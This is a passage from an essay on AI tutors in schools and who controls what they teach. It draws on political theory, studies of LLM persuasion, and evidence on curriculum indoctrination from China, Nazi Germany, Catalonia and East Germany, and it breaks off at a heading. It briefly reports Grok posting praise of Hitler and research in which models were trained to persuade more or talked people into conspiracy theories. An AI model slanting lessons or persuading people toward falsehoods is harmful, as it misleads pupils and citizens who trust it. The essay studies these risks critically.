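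Gutmann's theory relies on teachers to resist repressive orders, but they can't resist an instruction to an AI tutor if they don't know it exists. According to *Supplement for the Fifth Class* (Hauptli, 2026), she thinks improving how communities decide on book bans may work better than overruling their decisions afterwards. For an AI tutor, that would mean at least publishing any order to omit a subject, debating it before it takes effect, and leaving teachers free to raise the subject themselves.

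### Who should govern the tutor: a ministry or a foreign company?

The strongest reason for national control is accountability. In a democracy, citizens who object to what a ministry tells a tutor to teach can vote the government out, whereas Salvadorans have no vote at xAI. Gutmann makes a similar point about imperial China, where the state supported schools and selected officials by examination for thirteen centuries. She argues that even at its best, that system took from citizens a decision that belonged to them. A foreign company could also take that decision from citizens, even if its tutor were excellent.

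Governments can also argue that they know what their pupils need. A model trained mostly on foreign writing may handle the local language badly, or describe a border dispute as the neighbours see it. Durkheim's argument supports this claim, since the common beliefs that schools pass on have to belong to an actual society, and the world as a whole has no agreed set. A country that has rebuilt its lessons around a foreign product also depends on the company, which can raise the price, change the model or leave.

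Companies have noticed the appeal of these arguments. In *The next phase of Education for Countries*, OpenAI promises to help Estonia with "building sovereign capability". The Estonian project reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, and the country's education ministry leads it through a foundation. But the product is ChatGPT Edu, so OpenAI still trains the model.

A ministry that wants more control may also feel that it can't wait. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) writes for OpenAI that countries slow to adopt AI risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse. OpenAI sells what he recommends, but a government that believes him may accept a foreign AI tutor now and put off questions about control.

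The accountability argument also works only where people can remove their government. In a dictatorship, national control would give the tutor to the people most likely to abuse it and shut out a foreign company that might have refused to hide a massacre. Democracies and dictatorships can use the same language about sovereignty, so free elections, independent courts and a free press are better evidence of whether the public would control the tutor.

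### Arithmetic, a civil war and the duties of a citizen

A common teacher is easiest to defend on settled content, where people who start from different positions and can check for themselves reach the same answer. It is harder to defend on contested content, where informed people still disagree about the facts, how to weigh them, or what is right.

Universal agreement that seven times eight is 56 is no cause for concern, because anyone can check it by counting seven rows of eight stones. But Schrag mentions long and bitter American disputes over how to teach mathematics, even among people who accept the same secular standards of evidence. A single tutor could give every child the right answers and still entrench an inferior method, because there would be no other classrooms to compare it with.

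The causes of the American Civil War are partly settled. Mississippi's 1861 declaration on leaving the United States put slavery at the centre of its reasons. Historians still disagree about how much weight to give to party politics, economic interests and the misjudgements of individual leaders. A tutor would misrepresent the evidence if it presented slavery's role as just one opinion among many, and it would claim more than historians know if it gave pupils a definitive ranking of all the other causes.

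Historians' agreement about a war is good evidence when they had some reason to disagree and could have done so without being punished. It is weak evidence in a country that imprisons historians who dissent. One rough check is to compare what schools teach on both sides of an old front line. They will teach the same multiplication table, but if each side teaches that the other started the war, the agreement on at least one side probably reflects who controlled the textbooks.

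For contested history, Gutmann recommends a lesson that the historian Diane Ravitch watched in a Brooklyn high school. The teacher asked whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and kept asking "Why?" and "How do you know?" while the students argued and tried out different positions. An AI tutor can ask the same questions, but a pupil alone with a tutor doesn't have to answer a classmate who disagrees, and Gutmann wants students to learn to reason together.

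Some of a citizen's duties are matters of legal fact, such as who must pay tax or serve on a jury. Whether a citizen should fight in an unjust war is a moral question, and near-universal agreement wouldn't settle it. Some agreement is still useful. If most people learn to tolerate other religions, everyone can live more safely, even if they never agree on why toleration is right. Sherry describes Gutmann's good citizen as someone who also opposes laws that violate democratic principles and, as a last resort, disobeys them. A government that runs the only tutor has an obvious motive not to teach this.

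### The pluralist reply

Pluralists object that public control in practice means control by whichever group has the most votes or the most influence over schools. Schrag uses the example of creationism to press this objection against Gutmann. She would keep creationism out of science lessons on the grounds that secular standards of reasoning are "both a fairer and a firmer basis" for settling differences peacefully. Schrag accepts that scientists are the best judges of scientific truth, but he denies that it is fair to impose secular standards on citizens whose deepest convictions reject them, especially where those citizens are the local majority. He would let a majority add a doctrine that scientists find incredible, as long as it didn't replace the scientific account or promote disrespect for anyone.

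His objection also applies to the line between settled and contested content. Someone has to draw it, and whoever draws it for a common AI tutor gets a good deal of epistemic power. Most people can't check the harder cases for themselves. Schrag admits he takes the age of the Earth on trust and wouldn't know how to assess the evidence.

Sherry defends Gutmann's conclusion better than Gutmann does. A good biology course teaches evolution along with the tools for criticising it, while the sects that campaign for creationism treat scripture as beyond question. Teaching creationism as science therefore makes pupils worse at critical reasoning, which Gutmann's principle of non-repression forbids. This answers much of Schrag's objection, because a pupil who takes evolution on trust is relying on claims that other people can test and have reason to attack. By the same standard, an AI tutor would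 have to show its evidence and let pupils challenge it.

Gutmann also has practical objections to splitting up education. She thinks unrestricted vouchers, which parents can spend at a school of their choice, risk increasing segregation, and that handing schools to religious and ethnic groups has prolonged hostility between them. She argues that governments can pay others to run schools but remain responsible for non-repression and non-discrimination, just as they would remain responsible for public safety if they privatised the police.

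Yet Gutmann would accept private religious schools that teach a common set of democratic values, and some countries already pay for several kinds of school. A ministry could treat AI tutors the same way, requiring every approved tutor to teach multiplication correctly and explain the evidence for evolution, and letting schools or families choose among them. Families might then pick tutors that confirm what they already believe, which would bring the division she fears into a single classroom. Lessons like the one in Brooklyn would matter more there, because pupils would have to defend what they had learned to classmates whose tutors had taught something else.

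## The case that the power will be small or short-lived

Sceptics doubt that AI tutors will shape people's beliefs much, or for long. Condorcet and Mill, who feared a common teacher, and Durkheim, who wanted one, all assumed that it would shape what people believe. Some sceptics think pupils will resist what the tutors tell them. Others expect tutors that mislead people to lose customers. Still others expect personalised tutors to tell each pupil something different, so that no shared doctrine can form.

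### Why people are hard to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre (CNRS), argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that communication survives in a species only if both senders and receivers benefit from it. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop. Humans rely on one another's word for nearly everything, so they must be fairly good at telling which messages to accept. Mercier calls these abilities "open vigilance". We compare a claim with what we already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is well informed and means us well. If we can't tell, we mostly keep the beliefs we have. He thinks people today more often reject good information than accept bad. People who distrust vaccines, for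 example, have nearly always heard the correct account somewhere.

Mercier isn't worried about AI, though he says he doesn't know much about language models. The internet already has more articles on any topic than anyone will read, so the limit on propaganda is people's attention. He thinks that when opinion has changed a great deal, as it has on gay marriage in most Western countries, much of the persuading happened over many years in conversations with relatives, friends and colleagues, though he admits the evidence for this is indirect. If he is right, an AI tutor that tells a farmer's daughter that farm subsidies are wasteful has to compete with her parents, her neighbours and her own interests.

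Recent elections give the sceptics some support. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for 2024. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

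Experiments show that AI systems can still persuade people who pay attention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that developers could make models up to 51% more persuasive through further training and up to 27% more persuasive by changing their instructions, and that these methods also made the models less accurate. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) accepts Mercier's view that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, but still finds that models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

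Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, replies that researchers paid the participants in the *Levers* experiments to talk to the models. Outside a study, people avoid sources they dislike and find reasons to discount what they hear. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes research that found traditional methods of persuading voters easier to scale up than chatbots, even though chatbots cost less, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared with $100.

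This reply works less well for schools. A campaign has to find voters and hold their interest, while a ministry can put the tutor on the timetable. Even so, many pupils hardly use the tutors they already have. Pupils also have less basis for doubting what they are told. A thirteen-year-old learning about the Thirty Years' War has no earlier opinion to compare the lesson with and nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and her parents may know no more than she does.

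Mercier's own theory suggests that a tutor could be quite influential. He says that good arguments change minds most when people can raise objections and get answers, and he assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. He doubts that anyone could do this for a whole population, mainly because people don't have the time, but a school can require its students to spend that time. This doesn't mean a tutor could teach anything it liked, since good arguments are easier to find for true claims. But Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discerning and still denies that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

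The sceptics' case also depends on people having other sources. Mercier thinks that, over the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government succeeded mainly in stopping foreign media from changing the view of Ukraine that Russians already had. Nyhan and colleagues make an exception for governments that control how AI is developed and could build their preferred narratives into it. So the argument is much less reassuring if a slanted tutor's owner can also close the newspapers than if the tutor is one source among many.

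Even a small effect can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a country is split 51 to 49 on some issue, and its AI tutor moves only three people in every hundred from the majority side to the other. Few families would notice, but the former minority would now lead 52 to 48. If the country used several tutors with different slants, each with an effect of that size, much of the effect would cancel out.

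Researchers could test the sceptics' claim that people resist such influence by randomly assigning similar schools to AI tutors that lean different ways on a question with more than one defensible answer, such as whether a past land reform helped the poor. A year later, they would ask the pupils for their views on the question, without mentioning the tutor. If pupils still leaned the way their tutor did, even when their parents held the opposite view, the claim would be wrong. If the difference between the groups disappeared within weeks, or showed up only among pupils whose families had no opinion, most of the claim would still hold.

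### Competition and the case of E. G. West

A persuasive tutor has power only while people use it. According to the competition argument, a provider that slants its answers risks losing users to its rivals. The economist Ronald Coase similarly argued that listeners would be better off without a broadcasting monopoly. Rivals also have a reason to expose the provider's mistakes. Mercier says that in a place with one newspaper, nobody calls out its errors, but with several, it is hard for any of them to get away with something really false.

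Open-weight models should make it easier for rivals to enter the market. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so others can run and adapt the models without paying to train their own. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks open systems will win. He recalled in a speech, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy computers and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, ordinary hardware and free software had wiped out that business. If AI goes the same way, a school that dislikes its AI tutor could hire a local firm to build another.

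E. G. West's *Education and the State* (1965) makes the economist's historical case for relying on families' choices, and *Government Failure* (Tooley and Stanfield 2003) collects several of his later essays. Between 1818 and 1858, the number of day pupils in England and Wales rose nearly fourfold, from about 675,000 to 2.5 million, while the population grew by about two-thirds. School was neither compulsory nor free, and working parents paid the largest share of the cost, followed by the churches. West calculated that by 1880 over 95% of fifteen-year-olds could read and write.

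In 1870 Parliament created public schools meant only to "fill up the gaps". West argues that officials overestimated the gaps and ended up with half-empty buildings. School boards then used tax money to lower their fees, and many private schools couldn't survive the competition. School became compulsory in 1880 and free in 1891, and the private share of pupils shrank. According to Econlib's *Is State Education Justified?*, West thought schooling was already growing quickly when the state stepped in, and that the state should have helped poor families pay for the schools they were already using.

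Enrolment figures don't measure how good these schools were. Investigators thought one Manchester school was among the best of its kind, though its teacher, who was blind, had to interrupt lessons to turn his wife's mangle. In another school, twenty children sat on a bare floor because there was no furniture. West answered that an official report of 1967 had found grim conditions in some state schools too, and that it is unfair to compare real private schools with ideal state ones.

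West shared the fear of uniform teaching. One of his essays discusses William Godwin, an eighteenth-century radical who warned that national education would perpetuate a government's errors and "form all minds upon one model". West's remedy, applied to AI, would be to give families money for tutoring and let them choose. That fits fairly well with the chatbots that pupils use at home, because a family that dislikes one can quickly switch to another.

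The comparison fails when a school or government buys the tutor on the pupil's behalf. The parents West describes paid a teacher directly, could hear whether their child was learning to read, and could stop paying. If a ministry signs the contract, parents may never see what the tutor tells their child, and they can't reject it without taking the child out of the school. A ministry that wants a flattering account of a border war can choose the company most willing to supply one, so competition may even make the slant worse.

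Grok's record shows that a scandal may do little harm to a provider's business. xAI announced its agreement with El Salvador only five months after Grok's posts praising Hitler. This is one contract, and the government may have had good reasons to accept xAI's assurances. But if such a conspicuous failure doesn't deter a buyer, a slightly slanted account of a strike is unlikely to deter one.

West's history also shows how choice can disappear without a ban. Families in the 1870s were free to go on paying for private schools, but the subsidised school was cheaper. Similarly, if a ministry gives every child a free tutor, a family that wants a different one has to pay for it on top of the taxes that fund the official one. Families who do choose a tutor will notice rudeness or falling marks long before they notice what a history course leaves out, and some will want a tutor that shares their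 politics.

Open-weight models don't guarantee independent teaching either. LeCun is helping to organise Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would jointly train one model and then adapt it to their own languages and values. A hundred countries could each control their own tutor and still inherit the same mistakes from the shared training. Similarly, in his example of the internet, free software ended the old suppliers' dominance, but much of what replaced them, including the software in mobile phone masts, is built on one system, Linux. LeCun calls it "very dangerous" for a handful of proprietary systems to control people's information, and he wants governments to speed up the move to open ones.

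Contract and usage records could show whether competition works. If it does, a tutor should lose users after independent testers publish good evidence that it is slanted, or its provider should correct the slant to keep them. If neither happens, although rivals of similar quality and price are available, the competition argument is wrong for that market. Researchers should count families and ministries separately, since the argument could easily hold for families and fail for ministries. They should also count switches between models, not just between products.

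### A different tutor for every pupil

Some people expect AI tutors to make pupils' beliefs diverge. A tutor that remembers what a pupil likes and tends to agree with its user might tell a religious child one thing about the origins of life and an atheist's child another. They accept that tutors can influence belief but deny that the influence would push everyone in the same direction. Their position is in some tension with Mercier's view that people are hard to persuade.

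The harm would also be different, because pupils would lack the common facts they need to argue with one another, even if correct answers existed somewhere. Durkheim feared such a jumble of beliefs. Adding more tutors helps against a shared mistake but may deepen these divisions.

Personalised messages may have less power than they seem to, because they are hard to pass on. Mercier points out that people follow news and films partly to talk about them, and that much persuasion happens when someone convinced by the media then convinces a friend. An argument that appeals to only one person can't spread this way. *Levers* also found that personalising a message mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the model.

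There is some evidence that chatbots bring opinions closer together. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the most widely used chatbots against tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society. The chatbots differed subtly, but all had a depolarising effect. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media had moved it away.

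That counts against fragmentation, but it also gives some reason to worry about uniformity. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that models which converge might reduce the variety of views in society. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that the models can make people's language and reasoning more alike.

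Both worries could be justified at once. Tailored answers may differ only on the surface, like the lessons on bread prices told through football and cookery, and this can happen on contested questions too. Two classmates might ask the same tutor whether their country should build more nuclear power stations. The tutor might begin with carbon emissions, in an earnest tone, for the one who cares about the climate, and with the price of electricity and a joke about her heating bill for the one who wants to run a business. It could still tell both that the benefits outweigh the risks, although informed people disagree about that.

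This combination could be harder to detect than a single textbook. If the two pupils compare notes, they will find different arguments for the same conclusion and may take that as independent confirmation, even though both consulted the same source. Each then has a reason to feel more confident, rather than the warning that Condorcet hoped for.

A test of fragmentation therefore has to compare conclusions as well as wording. Researchers could put the same questions to a tutor as many invented pupils who differ in religion, politics and region, and record separately which examples it used, which considerations it stressed and what it concluded. Tests of steerability already do part of this. The prediction of fragmentation would be wrong if the conclusions stayed the same across pupils, even if the examples varied, while conclusions that followed each pupil's existing views would disprove the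 fear of one shared doctrine. The result may well depend on the subject, since a tutor could give every pupil the same answer about the age of the Earth and still adapt its conclusions about taxes to each pupil's views.

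## Whether controlling the curriculum changes what people believe

Governments have often rewritten school curricula to change what the next generation thinks, so the sceptics' claim that people resist such influence has been tested many times. Most of these tests prove little, because a new curriculum tends to arrive with a new government, and often with new newspapers and new penalties for speaking out. If pupils then think differently from their older brothers and sisters, any of these could be the cause. The more convincing studies compare people who lived through the same events but had different lessons because of when they were born or where they lived.

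### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks for senior high school (grades 10 to 12). The government was open about the purpose of the politics textbooks. The chair of the committee that rewrote them called the work an act of the state and expected it to influence a whole generation. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the old and new versions and found that the word "election" appeared 120 times in the new one, up from 2. New passages taught that a government's authority comes from the rule of law, that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause waste, instability and widening gaps in income.

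Provinces switched textbooks in different years, and in the year a province switched, only pupils entering high school got the new books. Pupils one year ahead kept the old books and took a college entrance exam on the old material. So two pupils from the same city, born a few months apart, could have studied quite different accounts of their government.

A made-up example shows how the researchers used this. Suppose province A introduced the new books for pupils entering in 2008, and province B for those entering in 2010. On a five-point scale of trust in government, A's 2007 entrants average 3.0 and its 2008 entrants 3.3. In B, where both groups had the old books, the averages are 3.1 and 3.2. Trust rose by 0.3 in A and by 0.1 in B, so the estimated effect of the new books is 0.2. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the provinces and anything that changed younger pupils'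 views everywhere.

The full analysis does this for all the provinces and entry years at once. It treats each student's answer as the sum of an average for the province, an average for the entry year, the effect of the new books if the student had them, and a remainder for everything else about that student.

Richer provinces tended to switch first, so the order wasn't random. But a false result would require some other influence that changed the views of one year's entrants without affecting pupils one year older. The results held up when Cantoni and colleagues checked for differences in school spending and changes of provincial leader.

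In spring 2013, the study surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, one of China's most selective, who had left high school one to four years earlier. Students who had studied the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. These differences matched the content of the textbooks. Most were about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, and the largest, in trust in local government, was about a quarter. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the textbooks hadn't simply made students more trusting.

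Other aims failed. Students felt slightly more Chinese and less like citizens of the world, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their views of ethnic minorities didn't change reliably either. The government also wanted them to care more about the environment, but their views moved slightly the other way, again within the range of chance. Political activity hardly changed, though undergraduates in China have few opportunities to vote or organise. The clearest change in behaviour was that students with the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds.

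The students may have only learned what to say. Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from existing social surveys instead of imitating exam questions, and students answered online in private. The answers don't look recited, since about 65% of students gave their local government 3 out of 5 or less, and more gave the police a 2 than a 5. Some self-censorship is still possible. If the books taught students which opinions are safe to express, that would also be influence, but a shallower kind than changing what they believe.

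The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded. The researchers later approached 446 students who hadn't taken part, and 347 filled in the survey on paper. The effect went in the same direction as before for 8 of the 12 groups of questions. Chance alone would produce at least 8 matches about one time in five, but the results on trust in government and on markets were also similar in size. It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller among other Chinese pupils. Peking University students are unusually good at learning what is in textbooks, which would make the effect larger than average, but they are also unusually critical of the government, which would make it smaller.

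The same method could work for AI tutors. El Salvador is adding schools to its programme in stages, so researchers could compare adjacent year groups in schools that joined at different times, provided someone had recorded the tutor's responses to students.

### From standard deviations to people

A shift of 0.15 SD is easier to judge as a share of the population. Suppose people's attitudes to a claim follow a bell curve, and people count as believing it if their attitude is above a certain threshold. If half the population believes the claim at first, moving everyone up by 0.15 SD raises that share to 56%. A shift of 0.10 SD would raise it to 54%, and 0.20 SD would raise it to 58%. The same shift persuades fewer people if the belief starts out rare. For example, 0.15 SD raises a share of 10% to only about 13%.

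The effect can also be expressed as a persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people who come to hold a view among those who otherwise would not. If agreement rises from 50% to 56%, then 6 of the 50 people in every hundred who didn't already agree have been persuaded, a rate of 12%. Across all the attitudes and behaviours that Cantoni and colleagues measured, including those the curriculum failed to change, the median rate was 8%, and for more than a quarter of them it was above 20%. They cite estimates of 3 to 8% for the effect of Fox News on American voters. Three years of lessons therefore seem to have been at least as persuasive as a partisan television channel, while still leaving most students who disagreed with the government unpersuaded.

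In the earlier example of a country split 51 to 49, the shift that reversed the majority is about 0.075 standard deviations, half the size of a typical effect in the Chinese study.

A textbook reaches only people in school. If each year's school-leavers make up about one-sixtieth of the adult population, and new textbooks raise support for a view by 6 percentage points among them, support among all adults rises by 0.1 points a year. It would take 30 years to gain 3 points. Changing textbooks is therefore a slow way for a government to shift public opinion, and its opponents have decades to change them back. A chatbot that adults also use could reach every age group at once, although adults have no exam to pass and can ignore what it says.

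### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Chinese students answered their survey within a few years of leaving school. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines whether such effects last a lifetime, using two national surveys from 1996 and 2006 with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. It counts respondents as committed anti-Semites if they strongly agreed with three statements: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims.

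Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after the researchers adjusted for education and other differences. Age alone doesn't explain the gap, because people born in the 1930s were also more likely to be committed anti-Semites than people born in the 1920s, who were older. The difference persisted more than half a century after the Nazi state collapsed, despite decades of schooling and public life that taught the opposite. Even so, roughly nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the definition.

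It is surprising that the surveys found so few extremists among people born in the 1920s, who spent more years in Nazi schools and had a worse average opinion of Jews than other people. The shortage was only among the men, since the women were more often committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and so didn't live to answer the surveys. Their explanation fits the finding that fewer men of that age had survived in towns with more anti-Semitic activity.

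Nazi teaching worked best where prejudice already existed. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties stood for election on an anti-Jewish programme. The estimated gap in anti-Jewish prejudice between people born in the 1930s and everyone else is about 4 percentage points in towns where those parties got no votes, and about 8 points in towns where they got 10%.

This study can't isolate the effect of lessons as the Chinese one does. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, and they saw Nazi films and read Nazi books. Towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members showed no larger effect, so Voigtländer and Voth suspect that most of the effect came from schools and youth organisations. Both were universal, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Children born in 1939 had barely started school when the war ended. Everyone born in the 1930s also went through bombing, hunger and defeat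 at a young age, which may have affected their attitudes, and comparing age groups can't separate those effects from the effects of indoctrination.

### Laws that failed or backfired

Some attempts to shape pupils through school have had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect. The best evidence comes from laws on the language of teaching. These laws are meant to shape identity more than opinions about government, and the Chinese textbooks also had little effect on identity.

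After the First World War, several American states barred German from their schools. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) found that the German American children affected were later less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War, more likely to marry other German Americans, and more likely to give their children distinctly German names. Lawmakers had wanted to make these children more American, but by these measures they became less so. Choices of spouse and baby name are better evidence of how people see themselves than survey answers, because people don't make them to please a researcher.

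In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) attributes this to parents who resented the laws and put more effort into passing on German culture at home, and to children from such families reinforcing one another. As evidence, Fouka compares figures on Sunday schools and German-language church services in places with and without the laws.

Other research on the same period found hardly any effect in either direction. SIOE, an association of economists who study institutions, summarises a study of laws that made English the only language of teaching. On average, immigrant children in states with such laws were no more likely to speak English, read and write, stay in school or serve in the wartime army. Most were becoming American quickly anyway. The laws did raise English literacy among some groups, including children whose parents couldn't read. These results are compatible with Fouka's, because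 the study covers immigrant children in general, while Fouka looks at the group whose language the bans singled out. Also, most American soldiers were conscripts, so serving in the army is weaker evidence of loyalty than volunteering.

Catalonia shows how fragile such findings can be. Schools there taught only in Spanish until a 1983 law made Catalan the main teaching language. Clots-Figueras and Masella reported in 2013 that people who had spent more years in the new system felt more Catalan and voted more for parties that wanted regional self-government. In *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation*, Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues also reported a significant effect of Catalonia's compulsory reform, which they compared with the Basque Country's policy of letting parents choose the language.

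Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, re-examined the 2013 result and found two weaknesses. First, the data came from a single survey in 2001, so everyone who had spent longer in the new schools was also younger. The original analysis tried to separate the effects of schooling and age with a complicated curve for how identity changes with age. When Caminal and colleagues used a simpler curve, the effect of schooling almost disappeared. Second, one of the original measures counted people who felt equally Spanish and Catalan as having a Catalan identity. Someone who went from feeling mainly Spanish to feeling equally both would count as a success for Catalan nationalism, though the change might be a sign of less division.

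They then used surveys from 2014 to 2020, with 18,081 respondents, in which people born in the same year appear at different ages. Ten years of the new schooling lowered the share who felt "only Catalan" by 5 percentage points, from 38%. Among native Spanish speakers, it fell by 9 points, from 15%, and support for independence fell too. Native Catalan speakers hardly changed in how Catalan they felt. The researchers suggest that Spanish-speaking families may have reacted much as German Americans did. They also point to Prussia, where higher central spending on schools between 1886 and 1911 increased the vote for nationalist parties overall but strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority.

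Teaching in Catalan may still have changed some people's sense of identity, and future research may overturn the new result too. Language laws are also an imperfect guide to what happens when a government rewrites the content of lessons. Parents notice when a school stops using their family's language. In 2012, according to VoxEU, tens of thousands of people in Hong Kong protested against a curriculum from mainland China before it began. Backlash like this depends on people knowing what the government is doing, and they might never find out about a slant in an AI tutor's answers.

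### Regimes that outlived their pupils' belief

Several governments taught one doctrine to every child for decades and still fell. East Germany is perhaps the clearest example. *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016) describes a school system whose official aim was to create a "socialist personality". In grades 7 to 10, pupils spent almost 14% of their lessons on two subjects devoted to socialism, and the aim shaped every other subject too. The national curriculum set out what teachers had to cover each week, and pupils were expected to memorise theories rather than discuss them. The state ran this system for about forty years. In the free election of March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the ruling party's successor won about 16% of the vote.

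The lessons may still have had some effect. People can reject a government and keep some of what it taught them, such as the expectation that the state will provide jobs. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella cite earlier research which found that life under communism had changed East Germans' economic preferences, although that reflects the whole system and not just its schools. People in a police state also hide what they think, so a population can appear loyal until it becomes safe to leave. An outside observer can't tell pupils who believed the lessons and later changed their minds from pupils who never believed them.

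Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella studied how socialist schooling affected people's later education and work, but didn't measure their beliefs. East German children who turned six by 31 May started school that September, while those born from June onwards waited a year. So among people born in the same calendar year who were still being educated when the Wall fell, those born from June onwards had one year less of socialist schooling. The researchers compared the two groups in their early thirties, and subtracted the corresponding difference among West Germans to remove the effect of starting school at an older age.

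One year less of socialist schooling raised the chance of completing a degree by about 2 percentage points, from around 15%. For the older pupils, this may have been because the state had restricted college to those with the right politics and background. Those restrictions ended before they could affect the younger pupils, born between 1974 and 1977. Men in this younger group were 2.1 percentage points more likely to have a job if they had spent one year less in socialist schooling. The researchers suspect that socialist teaching had discouraged initiative and independent thought. That remains a guess, but if they are right, the way a doctrine is taught can affect people who never accepted it.

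Franco's control of Catalonia's schools failed in a different way. From 1939 to 1975, his dictatorship allowed only Spanish in them and punished any breach heavily. According to Caminal and colleagues, families kept speaking Catalan at home, while underground parties and trade unions kept a strong sense of Catalan identity alive. Eight years after Franco died, the regional parliament passed the law that brought Catalan into the schools, with no votes against and one abstention.

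France spread its national language much more successfully than Spain did. In the 1880s about 75% of French children were in primary school, compared with 42% in Spain, and France later pushed its other languages close to extinction. Caminal and colleagues think this difference in investment in schooling probably explains why Catalan, Basque and Galician survived. By the time Franco's schools reached most Catalan children, their families already had a written literature and a political movement to defend.

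### When official teaching takes hold

Whether parents agree with what schools teach seems to matter most for lessons about identity or whom to hate. In Nazi Germany, such lessons built on what many families already thought. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader whom Voigtländer and Voth quote, wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and few were. The parents of German Americans and Spanish-speaking Catalans did push back against what schools taught.

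Families may have less influence over opinions about how a country is governed. Cantoni and colleagues found that the textbooks had much the same effect on students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party as on other students. In their VoxEU summary, which uses an earlier version of the results, the new textbooks shifted students' views of Chinese democracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Party was associated with a difference of only a tenth. This fits Mercier's theory of vigilance, since most teenagers know far more about their own language and neighbours than about courts or state-owned companies.

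The Chinese students knew that the Party had approved their textbooks, and they could find other views on the internet. Yet students who followed foreign media were affected about as much as those who didn't. This comparison splits an already small sample, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, it is some evidence that the existence of other sources isn't enough to protect people from a slanted teacher. A pupil who has no particular reason to doubt a lesson on elections probably won't look for another account.

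It is harder to tell how much examinations contribute. China changed its college entrance exam along with the textbooks, which gave teachers a strong reason to cover the new material. About 94% of the surveyed students could pick out the cover of the textbook they should have used. But the effects on most attitudes were similar among students who had specialised in science, for whom the politics test counted for much less. Only the effect on their scepticism about markets was too small to distinguish from chance. So exams may work mainly by ensuring that every class covers the material, and less by rewarding pupils who repeat it. If so, an AI tutor whose lessons were not tested in an exam would have less influence than a textbook, because many pupils would never reach the relevant lesson.

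A government can use coercion outside school to force children to attend, as the Nazis did with the Hitler Youth, and to silence people who would contradict the lesson. But it can't stop parents from talking to their children at home, and Franco's police failed to do so in 36 years. A company that sells an AI tutor has no such powers, but a ministry that buys one may already control the exam, the timetable and the police. The tutor would add a teacher that can answer each pupil's objections.

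## Who gains control when textbooks need approval

The Chinese government wrote its own politics textbooks. In many other places, private publishers write schoolbooks and a public body decides which ones schools may use or buy with public money, a system called textbook adoption. This system gives a government less direct control over the text, but people outside the government can also gain control of the approval process.

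### How a book gets onto the approved list

The details vary, but the process usually has six steps:

1. A board or ministry publishes standards that set out what pupils must learn in each subject.
2. Publishers submit books, having already paid for the writing, maps and pictures.
3. Reviewers check the books against the standards and may demand changes.
4. In some places, members of the public can object at a hearing.
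5. The board votes on which books go on the approved list, which often stays in force for several years.
6. Schools or districts choose from the list, and public money pays for the books.

In *Loewen v. Turnipseed*, the federal judge Smith (1980) described how Mississippi's approval process worked in 1974. Seven people chosen by the governor and the state's head of education had about eight weeks to rate 106 books. The state board could adopt a book only if at least four of them rated it favourably. Only publishers' representatives could present books to the raters. There was no appeal, and the approved history book stayed approved for six years.

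A small organised group therefore had to win over only four people. Its members may care intensely about one chapter that most parents will never read. Publishers also have more to lose from a controversial paragraph than from a dull one, since a rejected book earns almost nothing in that state for years, so they may avoid such material before anyone complains. More than ten publishers turned down *Mississippi: Conflict and Change*, a history book that dealt frankly with racism. Education Week's *Mississippi Schools Using Disputed History Textbook* (1981) reports that observers thought most of them feared losing sales across the South. Pantheon, which accepted the book, had never published a textbook.

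### The United Daughters of the Confederacy

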